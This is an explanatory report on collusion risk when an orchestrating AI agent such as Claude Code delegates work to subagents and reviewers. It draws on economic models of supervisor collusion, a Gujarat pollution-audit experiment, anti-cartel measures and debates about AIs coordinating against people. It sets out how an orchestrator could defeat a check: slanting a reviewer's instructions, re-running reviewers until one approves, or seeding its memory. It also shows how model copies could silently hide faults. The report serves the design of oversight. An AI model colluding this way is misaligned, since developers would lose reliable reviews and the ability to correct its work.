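# Collusion when one AI directs and checks other AI agents

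## One AI in charge of others: how the arrangement works

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model plans a step, uses a tool to carry it out (for example, to search files or run a command), reads the result and plans the next step. Coding products now often assign several agents to one task. One of them, the orchestrator, divides the task among the others, called subagents, and combines their results.

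Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the layout as a hub with spokes. Subagents all report to the orchestrator and generally do not see the full task. If the orchestrator splits the work badly or gives a part to the wrong agent, all the work that follows suffers.

One of the subagents is often a reviewer, an AI asked to judge whether a piece of work is correct or acceptable. If the orchestrator also writes the reviewer's instructions, picks the reviewer or helps train it, the work and the check both depend on the same agent. Both can then fail at once, either by accident or because the agents help one another get past the check.

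### A coding job from start to finish

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. In an invented example, a developer at an online shop asks Claude Code to make password-reset links expire after an hour. The shop accepts these links on its website and in its mobile app, and the developer mentioned the app earlier in the conversation.

Claude, the model behind the main conversation, acts as the orchestrator. It decides whether to delegate based on the request and the short descriptions of the available subagents. The developer can require a particular subagent by naming it with an @ sign, but Claude still writes the message that tells the subagent what to do, according to Anthropic's documentation for the product. Up to this point, the developer can see the whole exchange on screen.

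That changes when the subagent starts. A model's context is the text it has before it when it answers, and a subagent's context starts nearly empty. It holds the subagent's own standing instructions, Claude's task message, usually the project's file of house rules, and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. It does not hold the conversation, or the files that Claude has already read. If Claude's message leaves out the mobile app, the subagent learns of it only by coming across it in the code. The developer, meanwhile, sees one row with the subagent's name and a few words about the task. (Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, and then nothing said earlier goes missing.)

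Claude can also choose the subagent's model. If Claude names a model when it starts the subagent, that choice overrides both the model in the subagent's definition file and any preference the developer has set in an environment variable. If nobody names one, the subagent runs on the same model as the main conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an earlier edition of the documentation, lists the developer's variable first; in the current version, the developer needs a second setting to take the choice away from Claude. The subagent's tools depend on its definition file, which can, for example, limit it to reading and searching. Developers write these files themselves or ask Claude to write them, and Claude Code usually detects a new one within seconds.

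The subagent then works in the background. If it needs permission, the request appears in the developer's session with the subagent's name on it. When it finishes, only its final report goes back to Claude, while its searches, false starts and reasoning stay in a separate transcript. If the subagent succeeds, its row disappears immediately. The developer can open the transcript from a task list for thirty seconds, and after that it stays in a file on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default. A developer can reconstruct nearly everything with enough effort, but is likely to read only what Claude writes when busy.

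Suppose the agent reports that it has added the one-hour expiry and that all tests pass. The change covers the website, but the mobile app still accepts links of any age.

Claude now starts a reviewer. In one of Anthropic's sample definitions, a code reviewer gets tools only for reading and searching, a named model, and a standing instruction to give "specific, actionable feedback on quality, security, and best practices". The developer may have written the reviewer's definition, but Claude writes the task message, so Claude largely determines what the reviewer learns about the goal and where it looks first. The reviewer reports its verdict to Claude, which tells the developer that reset links now expire after an hour and that a review found no problems.

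In the password job, one agent commissions both the work and its approval. An auditor would object to this, because human organisations separate duties so that no one person can both initiate and approve a consequential action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists this separation among the practices that organisations should extend to AI agents.

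Claude does not control every part of the arrangement. A message from an agent cannot give the developer's consent to a pending permission request or change a subagent's permission settings. In one permission mode, Claude Code also runs a monitor, meaning an AI or ordinary program that watches agents' actions for signs of harm or rule-breaking. The monitor screens the subagent's actions and reviews its final report before Claude receives it. Developers can also add hooks, which are commands that run at fixed moments whether or not Claude asks for them. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* includes a hook that keeps Claude from ending its turn until the tests pass. If the agents cannot edit the tests, such a hook is close to an independent check, meaning one whose instructions, inputs, selection and continued operation the orchestrator cannot control. It would not have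 helped the shop, because the shop has no test for the mobile app.

### How other products differ

Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a newer Claude Code mode, the dynamic workflow, in which Claude puts its plan in a script instead of the conversation. The script can start up to 1,000 agents in a run. Tuggle and Chan (2026), in a work of the same title, use a dynamic workflow to fact-check a draft investor update with parallel "verifier" and "skeptic" subagents. Intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and Claude's context holds only the final answer. The orchestrator therefore has most of its influence when it writes the script, which contains all the agents' prompts, including the reviewers'.

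The developer can inspect more in this mode: the raw script before the run, and each agent's prompt, recent actions and result in a progress view. Whether the product prompts them to look depends on the permission setting. On the manual setting, it asks before each run unless the developer has turned off the prompt for a saved workflow. In auto mode, it asks only at the first launch, and it does not ask when permissions are bypassed.

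Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same basic pattern. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes specialised agents that run in parallel, with Codex collecting their results in one response. In an OpenAI example of a code review, one agent maps the code, another looks for errors and security risks, and a third checks documentation. The main difference is who starts the delegation. At most settings, OpenAI tells users to ask explicitly for subagents if they want them, but at the top setting, Ultra, ChatGPT delegates on its own. According to Willison (2026), coding agents widely supported the pattern by March 2026.

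This arrangement is less common outside coding. Reid and colleagues consulted contributors to an Australian government report who worked in insurance, finance and online marketplaces, and found few organisations deliberately connecting agents. When customer-service systems do chain agents, a router typically passes the customer's whole original query to one specialist agent, so little can be lost along the way.

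### Instructing, selecting and shaping

An orchestrator can influence the agents below it in three ways. One is through its instructions, including what it leaves out of them, and it can leave something out without any motive. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes starting a Claude Code session with written coding guidance switched on and assuming that the subagents would follow it. They did not, because a subagent receives such guidance only if the orchestrator passes it along.

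Selecting means deciding which agents run, which models they use, and whose answer is kept. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends several patterns that rely on selection. In one, a "tournament", several agents attempt the same task and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one wins. Claude Code's built-in research workflow drops claims that fail cross-checking before the person sees the report. This filtering is useful, but it also means the person doesn't see the rejected answers and claims.

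An orchestrator can get a flawed change approved even when every reviewer is honest, by starting fresh reviewers until one approves it. If each reviewer has probability *q* of approving the change, and their verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 20% and five attempts, that chance is 67%, so the number of approvals means little without the number of attempts. Claude Code caps the number of subagents running at once, at 20 by default, but does not limit the total over a session. Nothing in Anthropic's documentation suggests that Claude keeps starting reviewers until one approves.

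Shaping works more slowly, by changing what an agent brings to a job before any instruction arrives, through memory, examples or training data. A Claude Code subagent can keep a memory directory between conversations, and up to the first 200 lines of its main memory file load into its instructions each time. If Claude's task message asks the reviewer to record that the mobile app is out of scope, later reviews start from that premise, and a developer who reads only the current prompt will not see it. A coding session does not retrain the model, but a developer who trains future reviewers on an orchestrator's outputs or judgements gives the orchestrator influence over all of them.

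### Collusion and three things that look like it

Collusion is coordination that defeats a check, whether or not the agents exchange messages. It can occur between a checker and the agent it checks, as when a reviewer passes work that it has identified as faulty. It can also occur among the agents being checked, as when five subagents all leave the same problem out of their reports and the orchestrator finds no disagreement when it compares them. The word need not imply a human-like state of mind. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and make no claim about intent or understanding.

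In the password job, the developer's screen shows a change that misses the mobile app, an approval, and a reassuring summary. Collusion could produce this evidence, but so could three other failures.

In one version, the reviewer follows a bad instruction. Claude asks it to check the edited file for errors but doesn't mention the app. The file has no errors, so the reviewer approves. The same reviewer would have found the open route if Claude had given it the full goal. The fault is in the task message, and anyone who opens the transcript can see it.

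The reviewer may instead be lenient. It has the full goal and mentions the mobile app as a minor point for later, but it rates the work too favourably and lets it through. The author did nothing to cause this. Anthropic names one source of leniency, "self-preferential bias", which is Claude's tendency to prefer its own results when judging them. An author that learned of a reviewer's leniency could also defeat the check by exploiting it, but the reviewer would not be part of the scheme.

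In a third version, the author and the reviewer both wrongly assume that the app calls the website's code, so that one fix covers both. The reviewer would have rejected the change if it had spotted the gap. This is an example of correlated error, in which two models make the same mistake more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. If each overlooks the app in a share *p* of such jobs, and the correlation between their oversights is *ρ*, both overlook it in a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10%, the flaw gets past both models in 1% of jobs when their oversights are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, which is the same as having no reviewer.

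The author's and reviewer's errors are probably somewhat correlated. Anthropic notes that the workers are Claude sessions in all of Claude Code's ways of running agents in parallel. The author and reviewer therefore come from one model family even when they run on different models. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents on similar models fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias" when agents reinforce one another's errors. A reviewer that reads the author's confident report before reading the code is exposed to both.

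Only the fourth version is collusion. The author leaves the mobile route open to finish sooner, counting on the reviewer to pass it, and the reviewer sees the gap and passes it as its side of the arrangement. They may have exchanged messages, such as a note in the code asking the reviewer to let this one go. Two copies of one model could also collude without messages, if each acts on the expectation that the other will go along. In collusion, each agent's choice depends on what it expects of the other. The author would have fixed the app if it could not count on the reviewer, whereas a reviewer that is merely lenient will be lenient whatever the author expects of it.

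Collusion can be hard to distinguish from obedience. Suppose Claude tells the reviewer that the app is still exposed and asks for approval anyway. If the reviewer approves, it has followed an instruction, but it has also colluded in defeating the check, because it had been told about the exposure. Without that information, the reviewer would only have been following an instruction.

The difference matters for fixing the shop's process. A more detailed task message corrects the first failure but doesn't help with the third. A reviewer from another model family may help with shared mistakes but still be too lenient. Silent collusion is the hardest to establish, because a transcript with no incriminating message is equally consistent with leniency.

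### Why developers use it anyway

The obvious attraction of this arrangement is speed. Garg had four subagents working on one refactoring job, and the three with clear runtimes took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. Because they ran in parallel, all three finished in about 12 minutes instead of the nearly 25 they would have needed one after another. These figures come from a single session and were recorded while the fourth subagent was still running.

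Garg thinks speed is the lesser benefit. Everything an orchestrator reads stays in its context and competes for attention on every later turn, so he values subagents mainly for keeping material out of that context. He says this is a belief, not a measurement. Anthropic's staff make a similar case. They report that when Claude works too long in a single context, it stops early (in their example, after 35 of 50 items in a security review), favours its own findings, and loses track of the original goal as summaries replace the full record.

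Separate contexts also help with review. Anthropic recommends using a subagent as a reviewer because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation. The same separation makes the reviewer dependent on the orchestrator, because it starts with almost no context and the orchestrator writes much of what it receives.

The amount of work also makes it hard for a person to check everything. Anthropic offers workflows for jobs such as a 500-file migration or a backlog of bug reports too long for people to process, and nobody who delegates a job that large intends to read every transcript. Asking the person to approve each step may not help. Garg considered making the orchestrator list its planned subagents and wait for his consent before starting them, but dropped the idea because he expected he would soon be approving the lists without thinking.

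## What economics knows about supervisors who collude with those they supervise

Economists study supervision as a relationship among three parties: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In the password job, the developer is the principal, the subagent that writes the code is the agent, and the reviewer is the supervisor. The orchestrator, which starts both the subagent and the reviewer, fits less neatly into these roles and is discussed later.

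In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), Tirole worked out the three-party model that later economists built on, usually citing the 1986 journal version. His examples include a manager, a foreman and a worker, as well as a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

### What the supervisor can hide

Tirole's running example is a workshop where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees the pieces arrive but cannot tie pay to their true quality. A production engineer inspects a sample, which gives some idea of how carefully the worker is working, and then reports a number of faulty pieces to the owner, but may lie about it.

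If the owner can see every payment in the workshop, she can pay the engineer the same wage whatever the report contains. The engineer then gains nothing by lying. Tirole assumes that supervisors dislike risk, so a fixed wage is also the cheapest one they will accept. The owner can then cut the worker's pay for faulty pieces, just as if she had inspected the sample herself.

A private deal between the worker and the engineer undoes this. Every reported fault costs the worker money, so the worker will pay the engineer to report fewer, and on a steady wage the engineer loses nothing by agreeing. Tirole considers a contractor who both supervises and hires the worker, on terms the owner does not control. When the contractor reports faults, the owner can only cut the contractor's fee, so the contractor reports as few as possible and shares the saving with the worker. The owner learns nothing, whatever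 she pays, and would do better without a supervisor.

Tirole treats this as an extreme case. If the owner later sees a sign of true quality, such as customer returns, she can make the contractor's fee depend on it. The problem can also disappear if the contractor is willing to bear all the risk, paying the owner a fixed sum and keeping whatever the work earns, because hidden faults then cost the contractor money.

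In the 1986 version, the supervisor either finds hard evidence or finds nothing, and can hide evidence but not invent it. A principal who cannot stop a private deal between the supervisor and the agent can then at least offer the supervisor more to report the evidence than the agent offers to hide it.

### Outbidding a bribe

In a hypothetical case, a builder lays a faulty drain and a city inspector finds the fault. Hiding it is worth 100 to the builder. But for every 100 the builder spends on a bribe, the inspector receives only 80 in value, because a middleman takes a cut or the bribe is paid in gifts worth less to the inspector than they cost. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, call this kind of waste the dead-weight loss of collusion, and their comparison of pricing rules for regulated firms depends partly on its size.

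Suppose the city pays the inspector 50 for reporting a fault and nothing extra for silence. The builder can offer 70, of which 56 arrives. The inspector is 6 better off than with the reward, the builder is 30 better off than with a report, and the fault stays in the ground. If the city pays 80, the builder would have to spend the full 100 to match it and would gain nothing. The general condition is

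*R* ≥ *kG*,

where *R* is what the supervisor earns by reporting over and above what it earns by staying silent, *G* is what hiding the fault is worth to the agent, and *k* is the share of a bribe that arrives. When the condition holds, nobody offers a bribe, and the city still pays 80 for every fault reported. Its accounts will show no corruption and a large bill for preventing it.

The reward also has an upper limit. If payments from the inspector to the builder lose the same fifth, the builder receives 100 when the inspector sends 125, enough to make up for a bad report. With a reward above 125, the two could make money by planting faults and reporting them.

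Heavier punishment does not spare the city this expense. If the city fines the builder another 100 for each reported fault, hiding a fault becomes worth 200 and the reward has to rise to 160. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) derives this effect in a model with shareholders, a manager and an auditor, and finds that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments can be unlimited. Punishment must still be substantial, because auditors in the model are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

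Some principals are better off tolerating bribery. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, suppose that some auditors are honest and others are not, and that the principal cannot tell which. If ten inspectors each find one fault, and only one of them would take a bribe, the city has to promise all ten the reward. It then spends 800 to prevent one report from being suppressed. If a hidden fault does less than 800 in damage, it may be cheaper to allow the bribe, although builders who learn that bribery sometimes works will take less care.

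A builder can also pay the inspector in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In the drain example, suppose a visit has a probability *p* of revealing a fault and takes effort that the inspector values at *c*. Skipping the visit saves the builder 100*p* on average, so a bribe to skip it can give the inspector up to 80*p*. The reward must then be at least 80 + *c*/*p*. If *c* is 2, the reward is 84 when half of visits reveal a fault and 100 when one in ten does. The paper finds that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

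### When no bribe is needed

Now suppose that the inspector wants the houses finished before winter as much as the builder does. The builder does not have to offer anything. Silence is worth the full 100 to the inspector because no value is lost in a transfer from the builder, so the reward for reporting has to be at least 100 instead of 80.

The bigger change is that the city can no longer rely on a steady wage. In Tirole's workshop, a steady wage worked as long as the owner could see every payment, because the engineer had no stake in the result. But an inspector who values the finished houses at even 30 will keep quiet on a steady wage, with no payment or message for anyone to discover. If the inspector cares about the houses and not about money, no payment from the city will get the inspector to speak up, so the city has to find another inspector or get its evidence some other way.

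An inspector like this may just be lenient. But if the builder lays drains carelessly, expecting the inspector not to report it, and the inspector knowingly keeps quiet, the two are colluding without having discussed it.

Tirole thought most hidden rewards in organisations were not money. He cites the French sociologist Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their shops, because they mostly sided with the employees. He also described cases in which a controller falsified information out of common sense, or even in the general interest, so that the group could reach adequate results. Tirole counts these studies as evidence for his theory, but they fit equally well with foremen who liked their workers and took nothing in return.

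Tirole argues that long relationships make private deals easier to keep, which helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and rotate officials. He also expects organisations to replace supervisors' discretion with impersonal rules. One such rule is the Claude Code hook that keeps Claude from ending its turn until the tests pass. Rotating reviewers is less promising when they are all copies of one model, because if the copies share goals, which is disputed, they share them from their first meeting.

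### Inside and outside auditors

In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who are free but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are costly but never collude. They show that the best contract may include random external audits.

The drain example shows roughly why. Suppose the city sends an outsider to recheck one in five of the drains its inspector passes, and the outsider finds every fault. Hiding a fault now fails a fifth of the time, so it is worth only 80 to the builder, and at most 64 of that can reach the inspector. If the inspector also forfeits 200 when an outsider finds a fault it kept quiet about, silence costs it 40 on average. The reward the city has to offer then drops from 80 to 24 (64 minus 40).

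Whether this saves money depends on the outsider's fee. Suppose ten drains in every 100 are faulty and the inspector reports all ten. The city saves 56 on each report, or 560 in total, and pays for 18 outside inspections, a fifth of the 90 drains that passed. The city saves money overall if an outside inspection costs less than about 31. The outsider's drains have to be chosen at random, because a builder who knew which ones the outsider would visit could fix those and pay the inspector to keep quiet about the rest.

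Random outside audits are still partly useful when the inspector shares the builder's goal, because they expose one hidden fault in five whatever the inspector wants. But the forfeit of 200 only deters an inspector who cares about losing it.

The weak point is Kofman and Lawarree's assumption that the external auditor is honest. An auditor from an outside company is not necessarily honest, so it may not be external in their sense.

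### Dividing the supervision

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) compare a single regulator with several that each handle part of the task and have their own means of monitoring the firm. In their model, no regulator is public-spirited. Splitting the job leaves each regulator less room for abuse, and competition between them makes it easier for the government to prevent collusion. They attach the condition that the regulators' offers of side deals must be "safe", meaning that the firm accepts them whatever its private characteristics.

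A simpler case than theirs shows how a second supervisor can help. Two inspectors both see the faulty drain, and the city rewards only the one who reports it first. The builder therefore has to bribe both. If the reward is 40, bribing each inspector costs the builder 50, so the two bribes would use up the builder's whole gain. The city pays for only one report, at half the earlier price.

Adding a second inspector works only while the two compete. If they act together, they can earn only one reward of 40 between them, so a bribe of 60, of which they receive 48, is enough to buy both. If both want the houses finished, the second inspector adds nothing. Two AI reviewers running on the same model may count as one inspector.

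An orchestrator is closer to Tirole's contractor than to his engineer because it recruits the agents whose work it judges, an arrangement economists call delegation. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (2020), following Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, explains that an agent who contracts directly with the principal can refuse the supervisor's side deal and still do the job on the official terms, but under delegation the agent has to accept the supervisor's deal to take part at all. A Claude Code subagent works under delegation, since it has no terms with the developer.

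Faure-Grimaud and colleagues proved in 2003 that delegation is optimal in a simple model where the agent can be one of two types, for instance low-cost or high-cost. Celik showed in 2009 that delegation can be strictly worse than direct contracting when there are three types.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All these results follow from assumptions about what people want and know. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a change in who controls the auditor at working factories.

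Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in this study chose and paid a certified private firm to do the audit. As safeguards, the rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory analysis, would have cost roughly 40,000, so at least some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

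Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two heavily industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
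- Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning, half of them within ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured emissions at a sample of plants under the old rules. For soot and dust from boiler stacks, auditors there had put 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of readings above it. Of the auditors' figures, 73% fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

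The new rules cut false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old rules, with the reductions concentrated at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from accurate figures because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, it had imposed such penalties, cutting off power or water at about 10% of the plants. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

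The same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired them and who might check their work, so better auditors do not explain the difference. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues still find higher reported pollution under the new rules when they compare each firm with itself.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With higher pay alone, side payments would still be possible, and with re-measurement alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would not pay for the laboratory. They do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately.

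Under the old rules in Gujarat, the audits were not independent checks, because the plants chose their auditors and decided whether to hire them again. With no one re-measuring the results, that was enough to make the audits close to worthless, even though the regulation fixed the format of the report and the plants did not write the auditors' instructions. Under both sets of rules, the plants also knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance, so they could run their filters harder on those days.

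The study covers one state and two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other sectors. It also doesn't test the case where supervisors share a goal with those they supervise. The auditors had no reason to want pollution. They falsified readings to save money and keep clients, and they largely stopped when falsifying was no longer profitable.

### What replaces pay, reputation and liability

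In a system of AI agents, the orchestrator is like the plant in Gujarat and the reviewer is like the audit firm, but most of the incentives that influenced the audit firms are absent.

An AI reviewer is not paid for its verdicts. The closest equivalent is reward in training, a score that makes a model more or less likely to repeat what it did. Because training happens before the job, the developer cannot offer a reward for a fault the reviewer finds on the job. The developer can train the reviewer on work with known faults until it reliably reports them, but only to the extent that someone knows the right answers. If the orchestrator supplies the scores, the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the plant it audits.

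In Tirole's terms, the AI case is largely reassuring. The subagent has no money to offer as a bribe, and the reviewer is unpaid whatever it reports. Under those conditions, a reviewer with no stake in the result has no reason to lie. The remaining danger is that training has given the reviewer some stake in approving the work.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a reputation system in which a platform keeps a trust score for each agent and chooses low scorers less often for valuable transactions. The effect of reputation depends on who does the choosing. In Gujarat, the plants being audited chose their auditors, so audit firms had reason to become known as lenient. An AI reviewer that starts each job with a nearly empty context is not building a reputation, but lenient reviewers could still be favored if orchestrators or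 hurried developers keep picking whichever reviewer gives them the least trouble.

Dismissing an AI agent is easy but may have little effect. Idowu and colleagues suggest penalties that escalate from restricted access to valuable work, to temporary removal, to a permanent ban. They also point out that a developer could change 1% of a banned model's parameters and bring it back under a new name with a clean record. A human auditor who loses a licence also loses a livelihood, and cannot return under a new identity so easily.

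Legal liability has to fall on a person or a company, because a model has no assets to lose. Idowu and colleagues worry that this could punish companies for behaviour that nobody programmed and that investigators cannot trace to a particular agent or training choice. Liability could still help, since a company that pays for missed defects has a reason not to let the orchestrator choose the reviewer. But this would give an incentive to the system's designers, and the reviewer might never respond to it.

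The analogy fails most clearly over what the supervisor knows. Tirole's supervisor may have seen the fault and kept quiet, so a large enough reward can get the supervisor to report it. No reward will make a reviewer report a gap it has not noticed, as when the author and the reviewer in the password job share a mistaken assumption. The Gujarat auditors could have found the truth by having a sample tested in a laboratory, and the colleges that checked them used the same equipment and procedures. A second AI model reading the same code is a weaker check than a laboratory if its training gave it the same wrong belief.

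In other ways, AI work is easier to audit than a factory. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so a reading taken ten days later could differ from the first even if nobody lied. But an auditor can give an AI reviewer the same change again, or the same change with one sentence of the instructions removed, and compare the verdicts. Idowu and colleagues recommend such replays and complete logs of messages, actions and memory. Developers can also repeat far more than 20% of the checks, although human auditors would need to choose a random sample.

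### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups and propose an AI counterpart for each. Their examples come mainly from cartels and public procurement.

| Human measure | Proposed counterpart for AI agents | Test of the counterpart they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Penalties in training, loss of tools, exclusion | Simulation of pricing programs |
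| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for informers | None; a theoretical rule for pricing programs |
| Monitoring and auditing | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | None |
| Market design | Restricted messages, mixed models, changing partners | Study of collusion among language-model agents |
| Governance | Separate control of oversight, rotation, staged release, shutdown | None |

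The simulation by Chica and colleagues used simple programs that learn by trial and error what prices to set on competing platforms. Without intervention, the programs reliably learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers added a penalty for pricing above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, nearly to zero for large penalties. This is encouraging for pricing, where everyone can see the prices, but penalizing the approval of defective work requires someone who already knows the work is defective.

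Banerjee's 2023 leniency rule is theoretical. Under it, the first pricing program to break from a cartel is promised extra revenue, but only if the others then cut their prices to punish it. Each program does best by defecting first, so prices return to the competitive level and nobody has to pay out the promised revenue. Keppo and colleagues reported in 2025 that more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. This result comes closest to the systems in this report, and it supports using reviewers from different model families.

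None of these results comes from a setting where one AI agent judges another's work, so applying them to AI agents is largely a list of proposals. It also assumes that colluders are rivals who would each gain by betraying the others, which is true of cartel members but may not hold for AI agents. Leniency programmes exploit that rivalry. In the European trucks cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the scheme and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. A reviewer and a subagent with a shared goal are not rivals in this way, and a reviewer that does not want immunity has no reason to confess first to get it.

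Idowu and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Agents might file false reports against one another, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward, much as the inspector and builder plant faults when the reward is above 125. An agent that has learned to collude without representing it as collusion has nothing to confess. Shared training data can also make agents behave alike without coordinating, so a monitor that looks for suspicious similarity will sometimes flag correlated errors as collusion.

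Of the proposals by Idowu and colleagues, separating oversight from operation has the strongest evidence from humans. For example, they recommend that the team training agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. The Gujarat evidence supports this principle, at least for auditors who respond to financial incentives. It gives less support to rotation, which the researchers also recommend. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, but the plant also chose the next firm.

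## Arguments over whether AI systems would collude

Leniency programmes for cartels turn rivals against one another, but AI agents may not be rivals. People who study advanced AI have long disagreed about whether they would be, though most had far more capable systems in mind than today's coding agents. Some think designers can make collusion impractical, while others think that capable enough systems would cooperate with one another and leave people out.

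### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted superintelligent systems, which far outperform people, to check one another's answers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) addresses the usual objection that such systems would collude, making the checks worthless.

He starts from the premise that collusion is easier in some settings than in others. His list of conditions, which he repeats in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, comes in six pairs:

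| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few agents have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Defectors | It works even if some agents refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | Agents share histories and objectives | Their histories differ, or their objectives conflict |
| Communication | Any agent can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
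| Repetition | Agents decide repeatedly and see what others did | Each decides once and sees little |
| Common knowledge | All of them know these facts | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler then argues that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Someone who wants a reliable answer will ask several different systems for proposals and several different critics to review them, since any critic might expose a bad proposal. Designers limit connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies. They also tend to run a fixed model on one problem after another, with no memory of earlier problems, so an agent cannot reward a partner for having stayed silent or punish one for a betrayal.

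Drexler concludes that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they do not trust individually. He argues only that collusion is not inevitable, so he needs only some designs that prevent it, and an example of a design that fails does not refute him. But he assumes that designers can control what information reaches each system.

Adding critics makes a cover-up less likely only if they don't all decide alike. If each of ten critics has an independent 20% chance of refusing to join a cover-up, all ten go along about 11% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, they go along 80% of the time, the same as a single critic would.

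### Coordination without messages

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, claims that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another, so keeping them apart would not help. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response by another writer, describes the worry that the AIs might deal fairly with each other, with checks and balances among themselves, and still act towards people like a government that nobody can check.

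Copies of one model are the easiest case. Suppose an author and a reviewer run on the same model, both know of a fault, and neither can contact the other. If both hide the fault, each gets a payoff of 3. If both report it, each gets 2. If only one reports it, that agent gets 4 and the other gets 0.

An agent that treats its partner's choice as fixed will report the fault, because reporting gives a better result whatever the partner does. But an agent that expects its copy to reach the same decision compares only the 3 it gets if both hide the fault with the 2 it gets if both report it, so it hides the fault. If *p* is the chance that the other agent decides the same way, hiding is worth 3*p* and reporting is worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so hiding is better when *p* is above 80%. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to reason this way about a copy, but what matters for oversight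 is whether trained models do.

AIs that are not copies of each other would need to know enough about each other's designs to predict whether the other would cooperate. Each would then cooperate only if it predicted that the other would. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AIs could do this but that people could not take part, because we cannot follow an AI's reasoning well enough to rely on its promises. AIs with very different goals could also collude, since both may prefer dividing the gains to being switched off. Only exactly opposite goals would leave them nothing to gain by cooperating.

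*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* calls this kind of reasoning plausible but unnecessary, because ordinary self-interest would be enough. A reader of that essay likens the human designer to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial powers off against each other. The powers communicate better with each other than with the leader, and they see through the scheme. But the analogy assumes free communication, which is one of the things Drexler's design would withhold from the AI systems.

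Another reply to Yudkowsky is that the courts mostly work, even though prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant. Drexler disputes the assumption that intelligence always belongs to an entity with its own aims. A system that only answers questions may have nothing to gain from colluding. Training AI reviewers to report faults could also help, but a model with a hidden goal could pass that training for its own reasons.

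Drexler's critics doubt that his conditions are practical. Copies of the same model may have no reason to betray each other, models that work over the internet are hard to isolate, and language models share a lot of background knowledge because they learn from much the same text.

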